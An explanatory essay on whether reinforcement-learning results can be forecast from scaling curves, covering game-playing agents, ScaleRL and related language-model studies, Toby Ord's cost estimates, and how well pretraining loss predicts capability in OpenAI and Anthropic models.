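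Zheng and colleagues first ran small experiments to find how the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of experience in each update) change with compute. Without this step, a large run could disappoint simply because of poor settings. They then trained agents of several sizes at five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, with ten runs for each size, and estimated the best rating possible at each budget. The ratings fitted these lines:

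StarPilot: Elo = 241 · log₁₀ C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 · log₁₀ C − 1,987

Finally, they extended the lines to 10 and 100 times the largest budget in the fit.

| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Win-rate error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 |
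| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 |

The last column converts the error in Elo into a win rate, where 50% means the forecast was exactly right. For StarPilot at 10^19, an agent with the forecast rating would beat the real one 61.3% of the time. That is a fairly small error for a hundredfold extrapolation, since the fitted lines imply that an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 80% of the time in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax.

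Still, both forecasts for 10^19 were too high, and progress in Craftax had slowed considerably. For agents of the size that the researchers' formula recommended at each budget, the Craftax rating rose by 123 points between 10^18 and 10^19, compared with the 224 that the line implies. In StarPilot it rose by 210, compared with 241. The lines may be starting to bend, or the recommended sizes may have been wrong at 10^19, where Zheng and colleagues trained only one size for each game. The Craftax agent nevertheless scored 54.0% on the game's standard measure, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, though it trained on 135 billion frames of play and the earlier agent on 4 billion.

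Forecasts of the average return did much worse. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the returns up to 10^17 well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit even the smaller runs, and the error at 10^18 was huge.

Elo is smoother because it ignores the size of each win. If one agent scores 20 and another scores 21, the second wins and would get no more credit for scoring 40. A new skill that suddenly doubles the return can therefore raise the rating only modestly. Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly made jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic performance disappear by scoring the same answers differently.

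### Fighting and the dungeon

Below the range that Zheng and colleagues used for their performance forecasts, Craftax agents went through a change that the fitted line does not capture. The change stems from an exception in the game's rules. On most levels, an agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens, but the door from the first level to the second, the dungeon level, is always open. Fighting on the first level therefore earns rewards but isn't necessary. Agents still learn to fight more easily than they learn to reach the door, because it is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone.

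The researchers followed a smaller and a larger model as compute increased:

1. Up to 10^14 FLOP, both models improved mainly by fighting better and rarely entered the dungeon. At 10^14, the larger model was ahead.
2. At 3 × 10^14, the agents had learned to enter the dungeon and were avoiding fights. The smaller model was now ahead.
3. At 10^15, the larger model was ahead again.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the smaller model benefited because the agents were replacing one skill with another. Adding a skill takes extra capacity, which favours a larger model, but replacing one doesn't. A smaller model also uses less compute per frame, so it gets more practice with the same total compute. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this explanation. A direct test would be to lock the first door as well and see whether the reversal disappears.

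The researchers compare this to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, demonstrated with a very small example. A network faces two situations, each with one correct action, and some of its parameters affect both. If J is the probability that it acts correctly in one of them, the average size of the update for that situation is proportional to:

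- J(1 − J) in RL, where the network learns only when it happens to act correctly
- 1 − J in supervised learning, where the training data include the correct action

When J is 0.01, the supervised update is 100 times larger. Because the network uses the same parameters for both situations, improving in the first can make it worse in the second. By the time the network has mastered the first, it may almost never act correctly in the second, so overall performance stays flat for a long time before rising again. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each flat stretch was much longer than the one before. Supervised training on the two-situation problem involved the same conflict between situations but produced no flat stretches.

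Because the network and the task were the same in both cases, this is unusually direct evidence that RL's dependence on the model's own behaviour can make learning abrupt. It doesn't show how common the problem is. Schaul and colleagues noted that many complex RL tasks show no plateaus, and that having the agent take some actions at random can help. They also warned that plateaus tend to disappear when researchers average many runs. Zheng and colleagues combined ten runs for each model size, so some of the runs behind their smooth lines could have improved in steps.

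More recent theory also predicts learning in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that RL should move from simple strategies that earn little reward to complex ones that earn more. Its experiments in a gridworld, a simple artificial environment made of squares, showed this progression as a series of sharp improvements.

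### Forecasting ratings and forecasting skills

Zheng and colleagues' forecasts mostly succeeded, but they argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. They think the outcome depends on how an environment's rules and rewards interact with the learning algorithm, and that a different algorithm might scale differently. In support of this, a trend that held in two board games reversed in Checkers and Oware. The published results may also make RL look more regular than it usually is. For example, Hilton and colleagues chose their three simple video games partly because the learning curves were less noisy than in similar games.

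Even where a law holds, it predicts a rating, while a safety test checks whether a model has a particular skill. In Craftax, that skill might be entering the dungeon. At 10^14 FLOP, the agent could almost never do this, but by three times that compute it had learned to. A test of fighting instead would have shown the agent getting worse just as it learned the more valuable skill.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an Elo rating is relative to the other agents in the comparison and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. A developer can use a forecast of 2,267 to estimate how often the next agent will outscore the current one, which is useful for planning. To predict a skill from it, the developer would also need to know the rating at which that skill appears, and the obvious way to find out is to test agents above and below that rating. Du, Zeng and colleagues had the same difficulty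 with pretraining loss.

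## Can the results of reinforcement learning on language models be extrapolated?

A language model starts RL after pretraining, when it can already solve some of the problems it will train on, whereas a game-playing agent usually starts from random play. Researchers can therefore measure the model's progress by its pass rate on a fixed set of problems, rather than by a rating relative to other agents. Since 2025, several groups have fitted curves to this pass rate and used them to forecast later results. Many of the forecasts were accurate. They are the main response to the argument that only pretraining progresses smoothly, although they extrapolate much less far than the best pretraining forecasts.

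### The training loop

RL on a mathematics problem usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with a long passage of reasoning before the final result.
2. A program checks each result and gives the answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
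4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The adjusted model writes the next batch of answers.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and four are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

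### ScaleRL

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran RL experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 randomly chosen problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

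They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the points:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint.

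The researchers compared many ways of running the training and combined the best into a recipe they call ScaleRL. For the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and extended it to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run was still accurate at 45,000. To see how much results vary by chance, they repeated a smaller ScaleRL run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they took ±0.02 as the margin of error.

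These forecasts were easier than they sound, because both runs were already close to their ceilings. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues report a curve with a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if the pass rate had started at zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points.

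Still, the curve correctly predicted that progress would flatten. By the same constants, the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours brought 13% of the total gain, and the next doubling only 5%. The power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the same data would have missed this. Its adjustable ceiling came out at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

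### Unstable recipes and moving ceilings

The sigmoid describes only recipes that remain stable, and several did not. The study's first baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe modelled on the Chinese company DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000. In both cases, a growing share of answers were cut off at the length limit. Once 10–15% of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention.

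With GSPO, another version of the training method, performance sometimes dropped suddenly mid-run. Restarting from a saved copy restored performance for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. The formula has no term for these collapses. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL partly from the choices that kept training stable, so its smooth curve shows that RL can be predictable, but not that it usually is.

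A small technical change could also raise the ceiling. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which makes training sensitive to rounding. When the researchers switched the model's last layer to more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase of more than four times the margin of error. A forecast of 0.52 could therefore have been accurate for the old recipe but far too low for what the same model could learn from the same problems. The effect depended on the other training choices, however. Within the complete ScaleRL recipe, the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped Scout.

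Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, from 0.610 to 0.645, but it slowed early progress, moving the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the model with short answers had made 79% of its total gain by 5,000 GPU-hours, while the one with long answers had made only 18%. A developer who compared the two at that point would probably have chosen the worse one. Khatri and colleagues fit curves largely to avoid this mistake. They mainly wanted to find out which recipes are worth scaling up, and forecasting a particular run was secondary.

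The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not yet follow the curve. Including those hours hardly affects the fit for the longest run, where the ceiling stays at 0.645. In less stable recipes, early progress often stalled or departed from the curve, so a forecast from the very beginning of a run would be riskier.

A more serious limit is that the 1,000 test problems came from the same pool as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, also rose steadily with compute. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the 1,000 problems was still rising. A developer relying on a correct forecast of that pass rate would have wrongly expected the outside scores to keep rising too.

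### Straight lines and S-curves

AI companies often describe RL progress with a simpler, log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b · ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting pass rate.

A sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can fit the early results of a run equally well and differ only at larger compute. In an invented example, a run has a starting pass rate of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 2 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid's pass rate is halfway between the start and the ceiling, or 0.455. At 8,000, it is 0.30 + 0.31 / (1 + 0.5²), or 0.548. A straight line through these two points adds 0.093 for every doubling of compute.

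| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 4,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 8,000 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| 16,000 | 0.592 | 0.641 |
| 32,000 | 0.605 | 0.734 |

A developer who tested the model at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours would find that the three pass rates lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The line would predict a pass rate of 0.641 at 16,000 GPU-hours, which is above the ceiling, and a pass rate greater than 1 at 256,000. The sigmoid is symmetrical around its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so it looks straightest where progress is fastest. A developer can therefore infer little from a good log-linear fit about how much progress is left.

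### Mathematics, coding and planning

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws on benchmarks from outside the training pool. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

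The forecasts matched later scores well in mathematics but were less reliable for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and ACPBench, a planning benchmark. The average score across the five benchmarks was smoother than the scores on some individual benchmarks.

Neither law was better in both runs. When the model trained only on mathematics, its scores stayed closer to the straight line than to the sigmoid. When it also trained on coding, progress levelled off, and the sigmoid was more accurate on the mathematics and planning benchmarks, while the line overshot by more and more. The two curves had often been almost identical up to step 200, so the data up to then gave little indication of which would predict later scores better.

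The fitted ceilings were much less certain than those of ScaleRL. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the benchmark MATH500, the highest value the fit allowed. For the other run, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours but 0.380 with compute measured in training steps, although the scores were the same. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits. The ±0.02 margin for ScaleRL comes from runs that had already flattened, and a curve that is still rising contains far less information about its ceiling.

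The weaker forecasts in coding probably don't mean that coding is unpredictable. Khatri and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics and coding together, and its pass rate followed the forecast in both subjects. Their coding test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, whereas LiveCodeBench is a separate benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also propose an explanation for why such simple curves fit. In their mathematical model, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL shifts probability towards strategies that work. If there is only one training problem and the language model's skill at carrying out each strategy stays fixed, both laws approximate the true curve over a limited stretch of training. The maximum error grows roughly with the square of the change in the probability of choosing a working strategy over that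 stretch. This is a reason to trust short forecasts, but not long ones.

### From smaller models to a larger one

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used smaller models to predict a larger one, as forecasters do in pretraining. They applied RL to 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They then measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 problems from the same pool. For a model with N parameters, it followed a power law in compute:

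ln L = −k(N) · ln C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The number k is the model's learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would multiply the failure rate by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. Efficiency rises with model size towards a maximum, K_max. N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of that maximum. E(N) sets the height of the curve.

Tan and colleagues accurately predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model from the models with up to 32 billion parameters. They could also predict the later part of a run from its early part. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't specific to Qwen. Extra size brought smaller gains in efficiency beyond 32 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model for the same compute.

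They also tested whether RL needs a constant supply of new problems. For the same total amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit, learning the training problems at the expense of its performance on new ones. This weakens one proposed reason why RL would be less regular than pretraining, at least for runs of this size.

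In Tan and colleagues' formula, the failure rate keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, so there is no ceiling below a perfect score. That conflicts with the longest ScaleRL run, which levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues' formula and ScaleRL's may each describe their own data well, just as pretraining formulas with and without a floor roughly agree over a limited range, but the difference matters when extrapolating further.

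Tan and colleagues could also forecast only a narrow range of results. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, both easy and hard, but performance in coding and science improved little. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

| Forecast | Fitted to | Extended to | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | Models with up to 10,000 times less compute | GPT-4 | Up to 10,000 |
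| GPT-4's coding pass rate | Models with at most a thousandth of the compute | GPT-4 | 1,000 |
| Playing strength in StarPilot and Craftax | 10^17 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 100 |
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| ScaleRL, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Step 200 | Step 350 | Nearly 2 |
| Tan and colleagues, model size | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 |

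Researchers have shown that they can extrapolate RL results on language models by a factor of two or three, compared with up to 10,000 for GPT-4's loss and 1,000 for its coding pass rate. Longer extrapolations might also succeed, but the RL experiments don't test them.

Most of the RL forecasts are also easier because they extend a run that is already under way, in which the model, problems and recipe stay the same. Khatri and Cheng and their colleagues made forecasts of this kind, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from separate, smaller models.

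Developers rarely keep all of these fixed for long. Once a run flattens, more compute brings almost no improvement, so a developer who wants further progress will use a larger model, harder problems, longer answers or a better recipe. Any of these can change the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues define their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave for future work a law that also covers pretraining compute, model size and the amount of RL data.

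A forecast to twice the compute can still help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but how much warning it gives depends on the number of chips. Extending a run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes 26 days on the 80 chips that Khatri and colleagues used for a single run, but only five hours on 10,000 chips.

### Curves from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

The public experiments are small by the standards of the leading companies. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, as many as the longest ScaleRL run, though on older chips. This was only 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its first reasoning model, o1, and its successor, o3. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own charts to see what happens at that scale.

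When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. In the other, it rose with the logarithm of inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, which increases mainly when the model reasons for longer. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. It showed a longer RL curve when it launched o3.

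Two other companies have since described similar patterns. Meta announced its model Muse Spark in April 2026 and said that its RL now delivered "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). Cheng and colleagues describe Meta's curve as log-linear in the number of training steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, and charted the results on AIME and a set of hard coding problems.

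These curves suggest that smooth progress also occurs in much larger runs. They are weaker evidence that progress is predictable, because companies choose which curves to publish, and a curve that looks smooth afterwards might have been hard to forecast. OpenAI registered its prediction of GPT-4's coding performance before training finished. A similar prediction for a large RL run would be much more informative than another smooth curve.

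The slope of a chart also depends on whether it measures training in steps or in compute. Answers tend to get longer during RL, so later steps use more compute. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run, the fitted line for AIME 2024 rises by 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase in steps, but by only 13 for every tenfold increase in GPU-hours.

### Ord on the cost of RL

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much compute these gains required. On his reading, 100 times more RL compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which raised it from about 20% to 80%. On the longer curve for o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord concluded that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match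 the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

Developers could make such increases only because RL started from a very small base. Suppose a developer initially spends 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, for a total of 1.01 times the pretraining compute. Using ten times more RL compute raises the total to 1.10, an increase of 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 2, an increase of 82%, and the one after that raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. From then on, each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by almost ten. On Ord's figures, each tenfold increase adds only about 15 percentage points on AIME.

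In October 2025, Ord thought RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was probably not far below pretraining compute, and that the period of cheap gains was nearly over. He expected most further gains from RL to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive. On this view, progress from RL is smooth and fairly predictable, but it would become more gradual because each further step costs much more.

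In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he proposed a reason why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, that limit is a hundred times lower.

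The essay treats these figures as upper limits on what a model can learn. A developer can provide more information by giving partial credit, and one bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web forum comment. Ord suspected that the shortage of information would mainly make RL's gains narrower. Tan and colleagues found poor transfer from mathematics to coding and science, which fits this suspicion.

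The lack of information doesn't by itself explain why the RL line is so shallow. If RL needed a million times more compute at every level of performance, the line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep its slope. The line would be shallower if each step took more compute as training went on. For example, if answers lengthened in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow with the square of the number of steps, which would halve the slope. Judging by the fitted slopes, compute in Cheng and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the number of steps to the power of 1.4, so longer answers may partly explain the shallow line.

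### Objections to Ord

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from Ord's comparison. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

The group's more important objection is that a better algorithm can change the slope. In the ScaleRL study, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. The training problems also affect the slope. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 math problems, the slope on AIME 2024 rose from 13 to 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Ord's estimate of about 15 for OpenAI's models falls between the two, so it is plausible for the training recipes of the time but unlikely to hold for RL in general.

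Another problem is that RL and inference are not really alternatives. Ord attributes most of RL's benefit to models learning to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Without RL, the extra inference compute would have achieved much less. A company can compare the two slopes to decide where to spend its next dollar, but the comparison understates how much of the total improvement depends on RL.

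Ord also estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL compute. This is the least certain of his figures, and he called it an educated guess. It combines the ratio from OpenAI's charts with separate estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, including one from Jones's work on board games.

His point about the small base doesn't depend on any of these slopes. Once RL takes up most of the training budget, using ten times as much of it makes the whole training run cost nearly ten times as much. A better recipe changes how much improvement the developer gets for that money, but a curve fitted to the old recipe can't predict when someone will find a better one.

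## Does pretraining loss predict how capable a model will be after reinforcement learning?

Developers know a pretrained model's loss before RL begins, so if a lower loss reliably led to a more capable model after RL, they could use the smooth curves of pretraining to forecast that capability. A controlled experiment with small models found almost exactly this relationship. But figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 include models with nearly identical losses and very different abilities. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the experiment used the same RL method throughout and compared models at equal amounts of RL compute, while the companies changed their RL from one model to the next.

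### Chess models

Running RL on dozens of large pretrained models would be extremely expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess instead. The models went through the usual stages:

1. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for special cases such as castling or check.
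2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from worked examples to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move.
3. In RL, they attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right, and 0 otherwise.

The pretrained models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. They then tested the models on puzzles that did not appear in training.

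Most of the runs were too short to reach the flat part of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to ScaleRL. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted a log-linear law to each run and combined the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

- R is the pass rate after RL.
- L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the pass rate that a model with this loss reaches with a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref.
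- C_RL is the RL compute that the model actually gets.
- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, for a model with N parameters and T tokens of pretraining.

Pretraining loss predicted the models' pass rates after RL very well. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the rank correlation between the two had a strength of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 means that ordering the models by loss gives exactly their order by pass rate. Loss was a weaker predictor of their scores just before RL began.

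Models with more pretraining also tended to improve faster during RL, which widened their lead and probably helps explain why the ranking by loss became more accurate. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

Shen and colleagues checked the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its result from the others. The predictions were good when the researchers supplied the model's actual pretraining loss. They also used the formula to estimate results for models of up to 2 billion parameters, but did not train those models to check the estimates.

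A smaller test with ordinary text gave a similar result. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave the versions the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Those with lower pretraining losses improved faster and had higher pass rates.

These experiments don't show that loss itself is what matters. The 14 mathematics models came from a single pretraining run, so the ones with lower loss had also trained longer. The chess models differed in size as well, but they all learned from the same kind of data. We can't tell from either experiment whether two models with the same loss but different pretraining data would do equally well after RL.

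The results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. For the larger chess models, RL barely raised the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. By this measure, more pretraining was often a better use of the same compute. With a single attempt, RL brought large gains, and the best share of compute to use for RL grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A developer who divided compute this way would not keep the amount of RL constant as models grew.

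### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their main models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of its own models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also first author on the 2020 scaling-law study.

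OpenAI calculated its losses on a fixed set of code taken from its own codebase and kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. Anthropic used different text, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

To measure capability, Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed ECI to merge many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its standard form, the method assumes that:

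Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting the abilities and difficulties to all the known results puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can be rated without a score on every benchmark. The reference pages *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI* describe the index and Anthropic's changes to it. AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

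The figures in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's detailed account of Kaplan's post.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
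| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while AECI rose by 22 points. That gain is larger than the 16.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally that November. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

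The nearly equal losses suggest that the companies built several of these models on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones. If so, all the differences between these models came from later training, so loss could not have predicted them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The timing of gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits this view. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

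### Same loss, different RL

In the chess formula, RL compute is a separate term from loss, so the formula implies that a model with a higher loss can outscore one with a lower loss if it gets enough additional RL. Suppose two models both gain 8 percentage points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. With the same reference amount of RL, model A scores 40% and model B, which has a lower loss, scores 50%, so loss predicts their order correctly. If A gets 100 times the reference amount and B still gets the reference amount, A scores 56% and overtakes B.

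GPT-4.5 resembles B and o3 resembles A. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering and used more than ten times as much RL compute for it as for o1. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was a reasoning model, so comparing those two comes closer to holding RL constant. In that comparison, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

Anthropic's models from 2026 also follow their losses closely. The table identifies the internal models by their month on Kaplan's chart.

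| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, as the internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower. The rank correlation is 0.96, close to the chess result. But later models also tended to score higher, and Anthropic was probably improving its RL over the same months. The table shows that loss and capability improved together, but not how much of the gain came from pretraining.

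Even when loss and capability both improve, the ratio between the two changes varies. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141 and AECI rose by 27 points. Compared with the changes between GPT-4o and o3, the fall in loss was about 70 times as large, but the gain in AECI was only a quarter larger.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar mismatch over time. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index departed from its earlier trend at that point.

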